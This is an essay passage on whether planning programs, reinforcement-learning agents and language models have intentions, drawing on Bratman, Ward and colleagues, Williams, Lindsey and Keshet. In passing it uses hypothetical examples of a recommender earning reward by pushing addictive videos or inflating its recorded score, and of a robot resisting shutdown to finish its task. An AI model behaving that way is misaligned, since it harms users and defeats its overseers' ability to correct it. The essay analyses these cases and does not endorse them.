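
Bratman holds that people should rely on habits of reconsideration that serve them well, except when a habit is obviously leading them wrong. His 1992 paper ends with the conjecture that designers of planning programs might do without this exception. People need it because they have to justify both the habit and what they do on a particular occasion. A designer only has to choose the habits, by asking how well the program will do in the long run, and would include the exception only if it improved the results.

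Bratman allows that McClennen may therefore be right about some machines. If billionaires regularly offered programs a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin, a designer might do best to build one that would form the intention and then drink, since programs that would reconsider before drinking would never get the money.

The conjecture is plausible for a program that does not assess its own habits. But in 1988 Bratman and colleagues had already suggested that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the threshold for reconsidering if it detected that it was spending too long on fruitless deliberation. Such a program would evaluate its habits by their results and also decide what to do in the case before it. Bratman added the exception for people because they are in this position, so the conjecture is less secure for the programs that would be most like people.

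### Goal, utility, reward and plan

The differences between a goal, a utility and a reward are easy to see in a robot like Rosie. People often use the three words interchangeably, and then ask whether a machine that has one of them has intentions.

| | What it is | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A result to bring about | The display works | How and when to achieve it, and what to give up for it |
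| Utility function | A number for each possible outcome | 10 for a working display, minus 4 for using a new tube | What to do, until something compares the options |
| Training reward | A number that changes the program during training | A score after each repair, which makes similar moves more or less likely | Whether the program represents the score at all |
| Stored plan | A record of what the program has settled on | Replace the tube with the one in the toolbox | The remaining details, and when to reconsider |

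A program can have several goals that it can't achieve together, as Mara wanted both the concert and a quiet evening. A utility function specifies how to trade one against another, but it doesn't commit the program to a choice. With only a utility function, Rosie would have to compare replacement with repair again whenever it considered what to do next. Like Mara's decision, a stored plan commits the program to one option without making either more valuable.

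### Doing without plans

Some programs need no record of this kind to act as well as possible. In a Markov decision process, the method behind the restaurant-seeking program, the best action a in a state s is the one that maximises

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′. V is the total future reward the program can expect from that state if it acts as well as possible, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The formula accounts for the future through V, but no term in it refers to what the program did or decided before. If the current state contains all the information that bears on the future, remembering earlier choices would not help the program do better.

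Such a program can still look committed. Suppose it controlled Mara's week and had bought a concert ticket on Thursday. It would probably go to the concert on Friday, because it would no longer have to pay for a ticket. The ticket, which is part of the current state, would be enough to explain that choice.

The result depends on assumptions that rarely hold for people. It ignores the effort of working out V, which commitments were supposed to reduce. It also assumes that what counts as a reward stays the same, which rules out cases like Ann's, who wants a second beer at dinner and regrets it at bedtime. Finally, the state has to include everything relevant. If a friend is waiting for Mara because of what she told him on Tuesday, a program in her place would need a record of what it had said.

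A programmer could also put Tuesday's decision into the state. The program's next action would then depend only on the current state, but the state would contain something very like an intention. So the mathematics shows only that ideal agents don't need intentions when the other facts available to them are enough for choosing what to do.

### Trained by reward

A program that earns high rewards need not want them. In one common method of training, the program tries an action and receives a reward r, and the training software then changes the program's internal settings θ according to this rule:

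change in θ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the program takes action a in state s, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the settings to make that action more likely. The number α controls the size of the change. A large reward therefore makes the action much more likely next time. But r appears in the rule for changing the program, and the program need not take r into account when it chooses an action. After training, the programmers can delete the software that calculates r, and the program will work as before.

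The reward also doesn't determine what the program learns to aim at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that scores 1 whenever a person watches what it suggests. She will watch anything that matches her taste or is addictive. One system can earn the highest possible score by learning her taste, and another by always showing her addictive videos. A third might represent the score itself and do whatever raises it. All three would earn the same score during training, but only the third could be said to want reward.

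Researchers need cases in which these aims conflict to find out which kind of system the training has produced. If addictive videos stopped tempting the person, the first system would still show her what she likes, but the second would keep showing her videos she no longer watched. If the systems could raise the recorded score without anyone watching anything, only the third would do so.

Even the third system would have something closer to a desire than to an intention, because it could do whatever raised its score at each moment without settling in advance what it would do.

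### Intention without a list of intentions

A trained program usually has no list of intentions that researchers can read, so they have tried to define intention by what the program would do in other circumstances. Ward and colleagues start from a simple test. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

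In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off. If he were sure to get the money without a fire, he would do better not to start one, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 40 by starting the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

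Ward and colleagues refine this test in two ways. First, they apply it to sets of outcomes, because someone may give to charity for three reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Second, they allow what an agent intends to depend on chance. For example, a spy who wants to send submarines into a minefield intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east.

The definition matches Bratman's view of the two bombers. If the children were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would not need to bomb the school, but the strategic bomber would still want to destroy the factory. The definition also counts necessary means as intended, so a robot intends to stay on if it resists being switched off because it could not otherwise fetch the coffee. The agent's beliefs matter too, so the nephew does not intend to kill his uncle by running over a stranger.

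Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on how a system's behaviour changes with its circumstances, and use it to infer the intentions of trained programs and language models. The two versions agree if the system always adapts to maximise its utility. Real systems often don't, so a failure to adapt might reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of intention.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention in agents that act in Markov decision processes, in order to assign responsibility after an accident. The first measure, agency, is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of the event that any way of acting could have produced. The second, the intention quotient, places the agent's actual behaviour on the scale between them:

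intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a driverless car could have made the probability of a collision anything from 10 to 90 per cent. Its agency is the difference, 0.8. If it drove in a way that made a collision 20 per cent likely, its intention quotient is about 0.13, which suggests an accident. At 85 per cent, the quotient would be about 0.94. High values of both measures are evidence that the car was trying to collide. Since one journey is weak evidence, Cano Córdoba also examines what the agent would have done in similar situations.

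This measure can be calculated without knowing what the agent values, but it can treat side effects as intended. The strategic bomber makes the children's deaths almost as likely as he could, so his quotient is close to 1, although on Bratman's view he does not intend them. The definition by Ward and colleagues avoids this mistake because it depends on whether the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

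Both accounts capture part of how intentions control conduct, and Ward and colleagues also capture the connection between ends and means. Neither account requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with one another, to resist reconsideration, or to filter its later options. Ward and colleagues say that they are not defining intentions for the future, and their formal model covers a single decision.

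Davidson's 1963 theory had the same gap, since it could not explain the intention of someone who has decided to build a squirrel house but has not started. A BDI agent in that position would have an entry for the plan in its list of intentions. To test for an intention in a trained program with no such list, a researcher would have to find out whether two copies with the same goals and surroundings would act differently because one had already committed to a plan.

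## Do language models, or the agents built on them, have intentions?

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that continues text. Given "The cat sat on the", it calculates a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, with "mat" much more likely than "aardvark". A simple routine picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and nobody writes intentions into it, so researchers have to find out whether any of its internal states function as intentions.

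Suppose Mara asks an assistant built on a language model to buy her a concert ticket on Thursday. It replies, "I'll buy it on Thursday." If a friend had said this, we would expect him to have made up his mind, to work out how to get the ticket, to keep to his plan unless something came up, and to buy the ticket because he had decided to. The assistant could produce the same sentence even if none of this were true of it.

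### Which system would have the intention?

The trained network on its own is a poor candidate for having intentions. Thousands of people may be using it at once, and it may generate a reply to Mara saying that it will buy her a ticket while generating one to someone else saying that concerts are a waste of money. Her request doesn't change the network's weights, so any change after she asks is in the conversation or in something stored alongside it.

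A small change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. One response they consider is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. An agent asked to play chess may then want to win and have no interest in poetry, while the agent in another conversation with the same network is a poet. Alternatively, they suggest, a single goal such as pleasing the user may explain all this behaviour. That goal would be closer to a desire than to an intention, because it leaves open what to do about Mara's ticket.

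A conversation can also contain other people's intentions. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far, including the agent's goals, and that this affects what the model writes next much as a speaker's own intentions would. If Mara pastes in half a letter from a man who has decided to quit smoking, the model may represent his decision in order to finish the letter, but it does not intend to quit smoking. The case is less clear when the text is the assistant's side of a conversation, because the author the model represents is then the assistant itself, and it is hard to say how representing the assistant's intention differs from having it.

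Developers can also connect a model to a memory, a web browser and files, and they usually call the result an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large job into smaller ones and often write a bullet-point plan, which the model rereads and follows as it works. This plan is the closest thing in such a system to a BDI agent's list of intentions. If Mara's assistant writes "Thursday, 12.30: buy ticket" in a file, and a timer starts it up then, the system has a plan that lasts from one day to the next. Without a timer or something similar, no process runs between her messages, so the assistant won't buy the ticket on Thursday unless she writes again, whereas the forgetful man with the bills in his pocket might still remember them without a prompt.

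Goldstein and Levinstein object that current agents start each session without memory of the last one. But whether an agent keeps information between sessions depends on how developers set it up. Yang's system for sending messages days later, for example, stores its plans outside the language model.

### Looking inside the network

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for intentions in the network's internal states rather than in its files. His paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* checks two kinds of internal state against five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. His PhilPeople page, *Iwan Williams*, summarises the paper, and he explained the comparison in an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, also titled *Iwan Williams*.

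The first kind is called a function vector. If someone types "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that helps a model produce opposites, and other patterns for tasks such as translating English into Spanish. When they inserted the pattern for opposites into a model processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare". The pattern seems both to represent a task and to make the model perform it.

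The second kind comes from a study of rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model might write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a pattern for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. According to Anthropic, they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the patterns for the likely rhymes at the end of the first line and inserted one for another word, the second line ended differently. The same change made elsewhere in the text had no such effect.

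This is close to comparing two copies of a program with the same goals and surroundings but different plans. The instructions and the first line stay the same, but the second line changes because of a state that existed before the model began writing it. Unlike the restaurant-seeking program, a language model can use a record of where it was heading, because it calculates each new word using stored results from earlier words.

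Williams's findings about the two kinds of state are mixed.

| Property | In a person | In the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state serves to change the world, as an intention to put beer in the fridge does | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | It can concern next summer as well as the next second | Present over short distances |
| Abstraction | It can leave details open, like an intention to find a well-paid job | Present to some degree |
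| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | The weakest match |
| Planning | It leads to means and rules out conflicting options | Fairly strong for rhymes |

One complication is how the states arose. A heart has the function of pumping blood partly because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict text that people have already written. The "rabbit" pattern may have developed because it improved these predictions, and its power to produce the word may be a side effect. Williams thinks the case is stronger for models that also generate text during training. He also notes that while a model is processing what a user typed, the same pattern may only describe the text.

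The distances are also very short by human standards. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) puts them at ten or more word fragments, whereas a person can intend to retire in thirty years. Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that "Does it have intentions?" may have no clear yes or no answer. An abstract for a later collaboration, *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, is more favourable, reporting evidence that some AI models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art.

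### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Commitment is the weakest match because several rhymes are active at the end of the first line. Patterns for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" all influence the words that follow. Williams says that an intention should fix one option and rule out the rest, but these patterns only make some endings more likely than others. In ten runs, the same model might end with "rabbit" seven times and with another word three times.

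It is tempting to blame the element of chance in how the model picks words. Developers can reduce it with a setting called temperature, written T, which changes a word's probability p to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the words the model could pick. Suppose "rabbit" starts with a probability of 70 per cent, "habit" with 20 and "grab it" with 10, treating each as a single word. At T = 0.5, these become about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. As T approaches zero, the model nearly always ends with "rabbit".

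But a more predictable ending need not reflect more commitment, just as Mara could want the concert most on Monday without having decided to go. Chance doesn't rule out commitment either, since the man choosing between two bookshops might toss a coin and then stick with the result. Commitment depends on whether the choice changes what happens afterwards.

Friedman and Duede question Williams's finding on different grounds. People who have made a plan often keep a second one in reserve, and this affects how they carry out the first. Mara might intend to take the tram but leave early enough to walk if it doesn't come. Similarly, "habit" might be the model's Plan B. So an intention need not remove every trace of the alternatives. Still, Mara has settled on the tram and would walk only if it didn't come. The rhyme experiments don't show whether "rabbit" and "habit" differ in this way or only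 in strength.

Each rhyme may be a partial intention, like the competing plans to return and to renew the library books in Holton's example. But in that example the second plan is a backup for the first, and it isn't clear that the model needs a backup rhyme.

Researchers could look for commitment by adapting the experiment that pushed players towards the restaurant they had not chosen. They would let the model write half a line with "rabbit" as the leading rhyme, then insert a word that fits "habit" slightly better. If the model ended the line with "rabbit" more often than a fresh copy given the same half-line without the earlier state, that would be some evidence that it had settled on a rhyme.

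### What a planned word requires

A planned rhyme is more like an intention if it also shapes the words before it. If Mara intends to go to the concert, she has to find a way to the hall. Similarly, a model that is going to end a line with "rabbit" has to write a line that can sensibly end with that word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the pattern for "rabbit" influenced the earlier words as well as the last one. Williams also describes a pattern for producing a rhyme with "it" that activates the patterns for particular words such as "rabbit", which looks a little like moving from an end to a means.

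*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it has an internal state that helps cause both the planned word and an earlier word that prepares for it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first rather than "a". Some models have an internal pattern for "accountant" that causes them to write "an", and removing the pattern changes what they write. Models have more trouble planning couplets. They often identify a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

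Other evidence looks more favourable, at first, to the idea that models have intentions. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters each, on 1,050 lines of verse from 10 rhyme families and 500 questions designed to have one of 20 nouns as the answer. The researchers could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by changing a model's internal state at the end of the first line. In the questions, a planned answer such as "elephant" affected whether the model wrote "an".

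The two sets of results are compatible. Strengthening the pattern for a word can show whether a model is able to write towards it, but not whether it would do so without that intervention. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports more planning when researchers steer models towards a word, especially in larger models. An unassisted model may often be like someone who knows where she would like to end up but hasn't yet thought about how to get there.

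Agents that write plans down do much better at finding means. A coding agent can work out that it needs to fix one file before another, run a test, and try something else if the test fails. It is less clear whether its plans have to be consistent. If the assistant's file contains the line "buy ticket, 40 euros" and Mara later asks it to spend no more than 30 euros this week, the model may detect the conflict when it reads both, but it has nothing like the robot Rosie's filter to guarantee that it will. If developers added a separate program to check for such conflicts, the complete system would meet Bratman's demand for consistency more reliably than the language model alone.

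### Keeping to the plan

Stability is hard to judge because a language model's behaviour depends so much on the preceding text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss tests in which ChatGPT played the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to share money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, the older version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals, while the newer version's proposals stayed the same. But the newer version asked for a smaller share as responder after it had made a proposal.

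Goldstein and Levinstein think this behaviour suggests that the models can take account of other players, and they see games as a promising place to look for complex plans. The behaviour is weaker evidence of stability, because a change after playing another role shows that earlier events affected the model, but an intention should also prevent some later events from affecting what the agent does.

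Researchers can look for both effects with simple navigation tests. They ask an agent built on a language model to reach a goal on a grid, then change the grid's size, the obstacles or the goals. In one set of tests, the agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach another goal first, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. This shows that its goal was less protected from irrelevant alternatives than a stable plan should be. The agent may still have had an intention, since a person who has settled on a destination can also get distracted.

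Longer tasks provide better evidence. Coding agents can keep working towards one result over many steps, and Goldstein and Levinstein find their competence hard to dismiss. They still hesitate, partly because the user sets the agent's goal. This reason seems weak, since an employee who buys a ticket because her manager asked her to may intend to buy it as firmly as Mara does. Their more serious worry is that training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request can conflict, and the agent may have no fixed way of ranking them. They conclude that there is strong evidence of representation in language models, but that it remains open whether these systems have stable enough dispositions to act.

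A written plan can make up for some of this instability, because the agent can reread the same words even after a long stretch of other work. But it can also make the agent too rigid. If Mara's assistant reads "buy ticket" on Thursday after the hall has burned down, it should not follow the plan. Bratman's kind of stability requires the agent to recognize which new information should make it reconsider a decision. Testing this would require varying the wording of a request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the agent can see, then checking that it changes its plan only when the reasons for the plan have changed.

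### "Did you mean to say that?"

The rhyme experiment is good evidence that an earlier state can cause a later word. The pattern for "rabbit" also affects the words in between, so this isn't like the case where a magnet jerks a man's arm up after he tries to raise it. Desires can also cause what they are for, but Searle thinks only an intention has to do so to be fulfilled. If researchers typed "rabbit" at the end of the line, the ending would match what the model had planned, but the plan would not have produced it. The experiment doesn't show whether this makes any difference to the model.

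Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied a case in which it does seem to make a difference. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically answered that the word was an accident.

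The model might have reached this verdict just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an odd reply. To test this, Lindsey left the text unchanged and added a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the inserted answer. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of bread. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the inserted answer did not have a similar effect, so the model's verdict depended partly on its earlier state. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other models.

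Lindsey describes this as recalling prior "intentions", by which he means the model's earlier predictions of what it would write. The result is interesting for Searle's theory because the model treats a word as its own only if the right sort of state came before it. But that state did not cause the word, since Lindsey inserted both "bread" and the pattern for it. The model still accepted the word as intentional, so it seems to have checked whether its earlier state matched the word, not whether that state had produced it.

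Mara would make the same mistake if she had decided to raise her arm, the man beside her lifted it first, and she later said she had raised it on purpose. Her mistake wouldn't change what her intention required. So the model's mistake means the experiment can't show that it has a state with Searle's condition, but doesn't prove that it lacks one.

The simplest explanation doesn't require a general awareness of intentions. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a specialised mechanism for comparing its output with what it had been likely to write, which would help it detect words that users have falsely presented as its own. He also found that this ability depended on a different part of the network from the one most important for noticing inserted "thoughts". He calls these abilities highly unreliable and notes that the artificial patterns create a situation that never occurs in training.

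### Meaning for whom?

Searle could reject all this evidence on more basic grounds. He distinguishes the intentionality of thoughts, which are about things in their own right, from the derived intentionality of things that people interpret. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. On this view, "buy ticket" in an assistant's file is about a ticket only because its makers and users read it that way, and the same is true of the patterns inside the network.

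Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, builds on this distinction to argue that language models cannot be morally responsible. For Keshet, responsibility requires commitments, which an agent can have only if its states mean something to it and it can treat its actions as its own. Someone who intends to keep a promise, for example, understands what she is committed to and can recognise if she breaks the promise. Keshet argues that a language model only calculates probabilities and picks from them, and that a random pick is not a choice. Keshet adds that writing out several lines of reasoning first doesn't make it one, because the model selects among them by likelihood or consistency, without endorsing any of them.

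Keshet is right that adding randomness does not create an author, but it is harder to show that a system which produces words from probabilities must lack intrinsic intentionality. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Another program could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played well from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a system to predict text can lead it to represent the world, because doing so improves its predictions. People also learn many things by picking up patterns, and we don't conclude from this that they understand nothing.

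Keshet can reply that the map of the board means something to the researchers but nothing to the model. The same reply would apply to any other internal state they might discover, so it is hard to know what evidence could count against it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so a better understanding of the network's internals may not end them.

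Some of Keshet's claims are easier to check. He says that models do not sample words during training, but this is true only of the first stage. Developers often then train a model on answers it has generated, rewarding the better ones. He also says that producing an output involves no self-reference or ownership. However, Lindsey found that some models compare an answer with their own earlier states before disowning it. This comparison falls far short of taking responsibility, but it means that how a model picks words is not enough to establish Keshet's claim.

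In another of Keshet's examples, a model generates a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a defense of breaking them in the next, and it cannot reconcile the two. This makes it hard to treat the network as the bearer of a commitment. An agent that keeps a record of its outputs could at least detect the conflict. Even if the record has only derived intentionality, it could guide the agent's planning in the way Bratman's theory requires. The system might then have something that works like an intention, although nobody should blame it for failing to carry one out.

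### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can look inside a network and tell which mental state they have found. Their main example is the difference between belief and what philosophers call acceptance. A builder who doesn't believe the work will run late may still plan on the assumption that it will, to be safe. This acceptance guides what she does just as a belief would, and an internal pattern might fit either description. To tell the two apart, someone would have to see whether she still made the assumption when less depended on it.

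The same difficulty arises in telling intentions from strong desires. A pattern that makes "rabbit" more likely could be either, and researchers can learn more by changing the situation and seeing whether the model keeps to its choice. Friedman and Duede compare studying isolated parts of a network with trying to discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. They think researchers should use observations of behaviour in many settings to decide what to look for inside the network, but they don't reject internal evidence.

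Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Daniel Dennett and Davidson both held this view in some form. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, defends talking about language models in this way. A hammer's design explains what it does better than a desire to hit nails would, but explaining a chatbot's replies by its design alone is much less useful. An interpretationist can therefore say that a coding agent intends to fix a program without first settling whether the agent's states have intrinsic meaning.

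Keshet answers that a useful way to predict a system doesn't show that it has commitments. That is a good reply if commitment requires an inner point of view, but interpretationists deny that it does. They face a different problem in separating intentions from desires. A program that has already paid for a ticket may go to the concert because going now costs little, and look as committed as Mara. To tell the difference, observers would have to compare it with a program in the same circumstances that had made no plan. Internal interventions like those in the rhyme experiment are a good way to set up that comparison.

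### A plan that someone else can delete

Gilbert holds that only the person who made a decision can cancel it. But Mara can delete "buy ticket" from the assistant's file, and the assistant's developer can change how it responds to the file. Gilbert's theory was not designed for this case, so applying it here extends it.

Other people's ability to erase the plan doesn't by itself rule out a commitment. Forgetting a decision doesn't rescind it, so Mara's decision would still stand if a hypnotist made her forget about the concert.

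For the assistant to be committed in the same way, its decision would have to survive the deletion of the file. If Mara deletes the line because she no longer wants to go, the assistant makes no mistake by doing nothing on Thursday. If a hacker deletes it, something has gone wrong, and Mara could reasonably complain to the company that the assistant had not done what she asked. But her instruction, rather than any decision by the assistant, still stands after the hacker's deletion, and she can withdraw it whenever she likes.

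The idea of a joint commitment doesn't fit Mara and the program any better. Mara and a human assistant could agree that only she can end their joint commitment, and he would then be bound until she released him. To say the same of the program, we would need to know that "I'll buy it on Thursday" expressed its readiness to be bound and wasn't just a likely reply to her request.

It would also have to be clear whether the commitment bound the network or the whole system. Suppose the developer replaces the network on Wednesday night, and on Thursday the new one reads the old file and buys the ticket. If the commitment bound only the old network, that network is no longer there to keep it. If it bound the whole system, the system has kept it, but the developer could also have made the system drop the plan by installing a network that ignored the file. That would be like someone else changing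 a person's mind for her, and Gilbert's theory requires that she change it herself.
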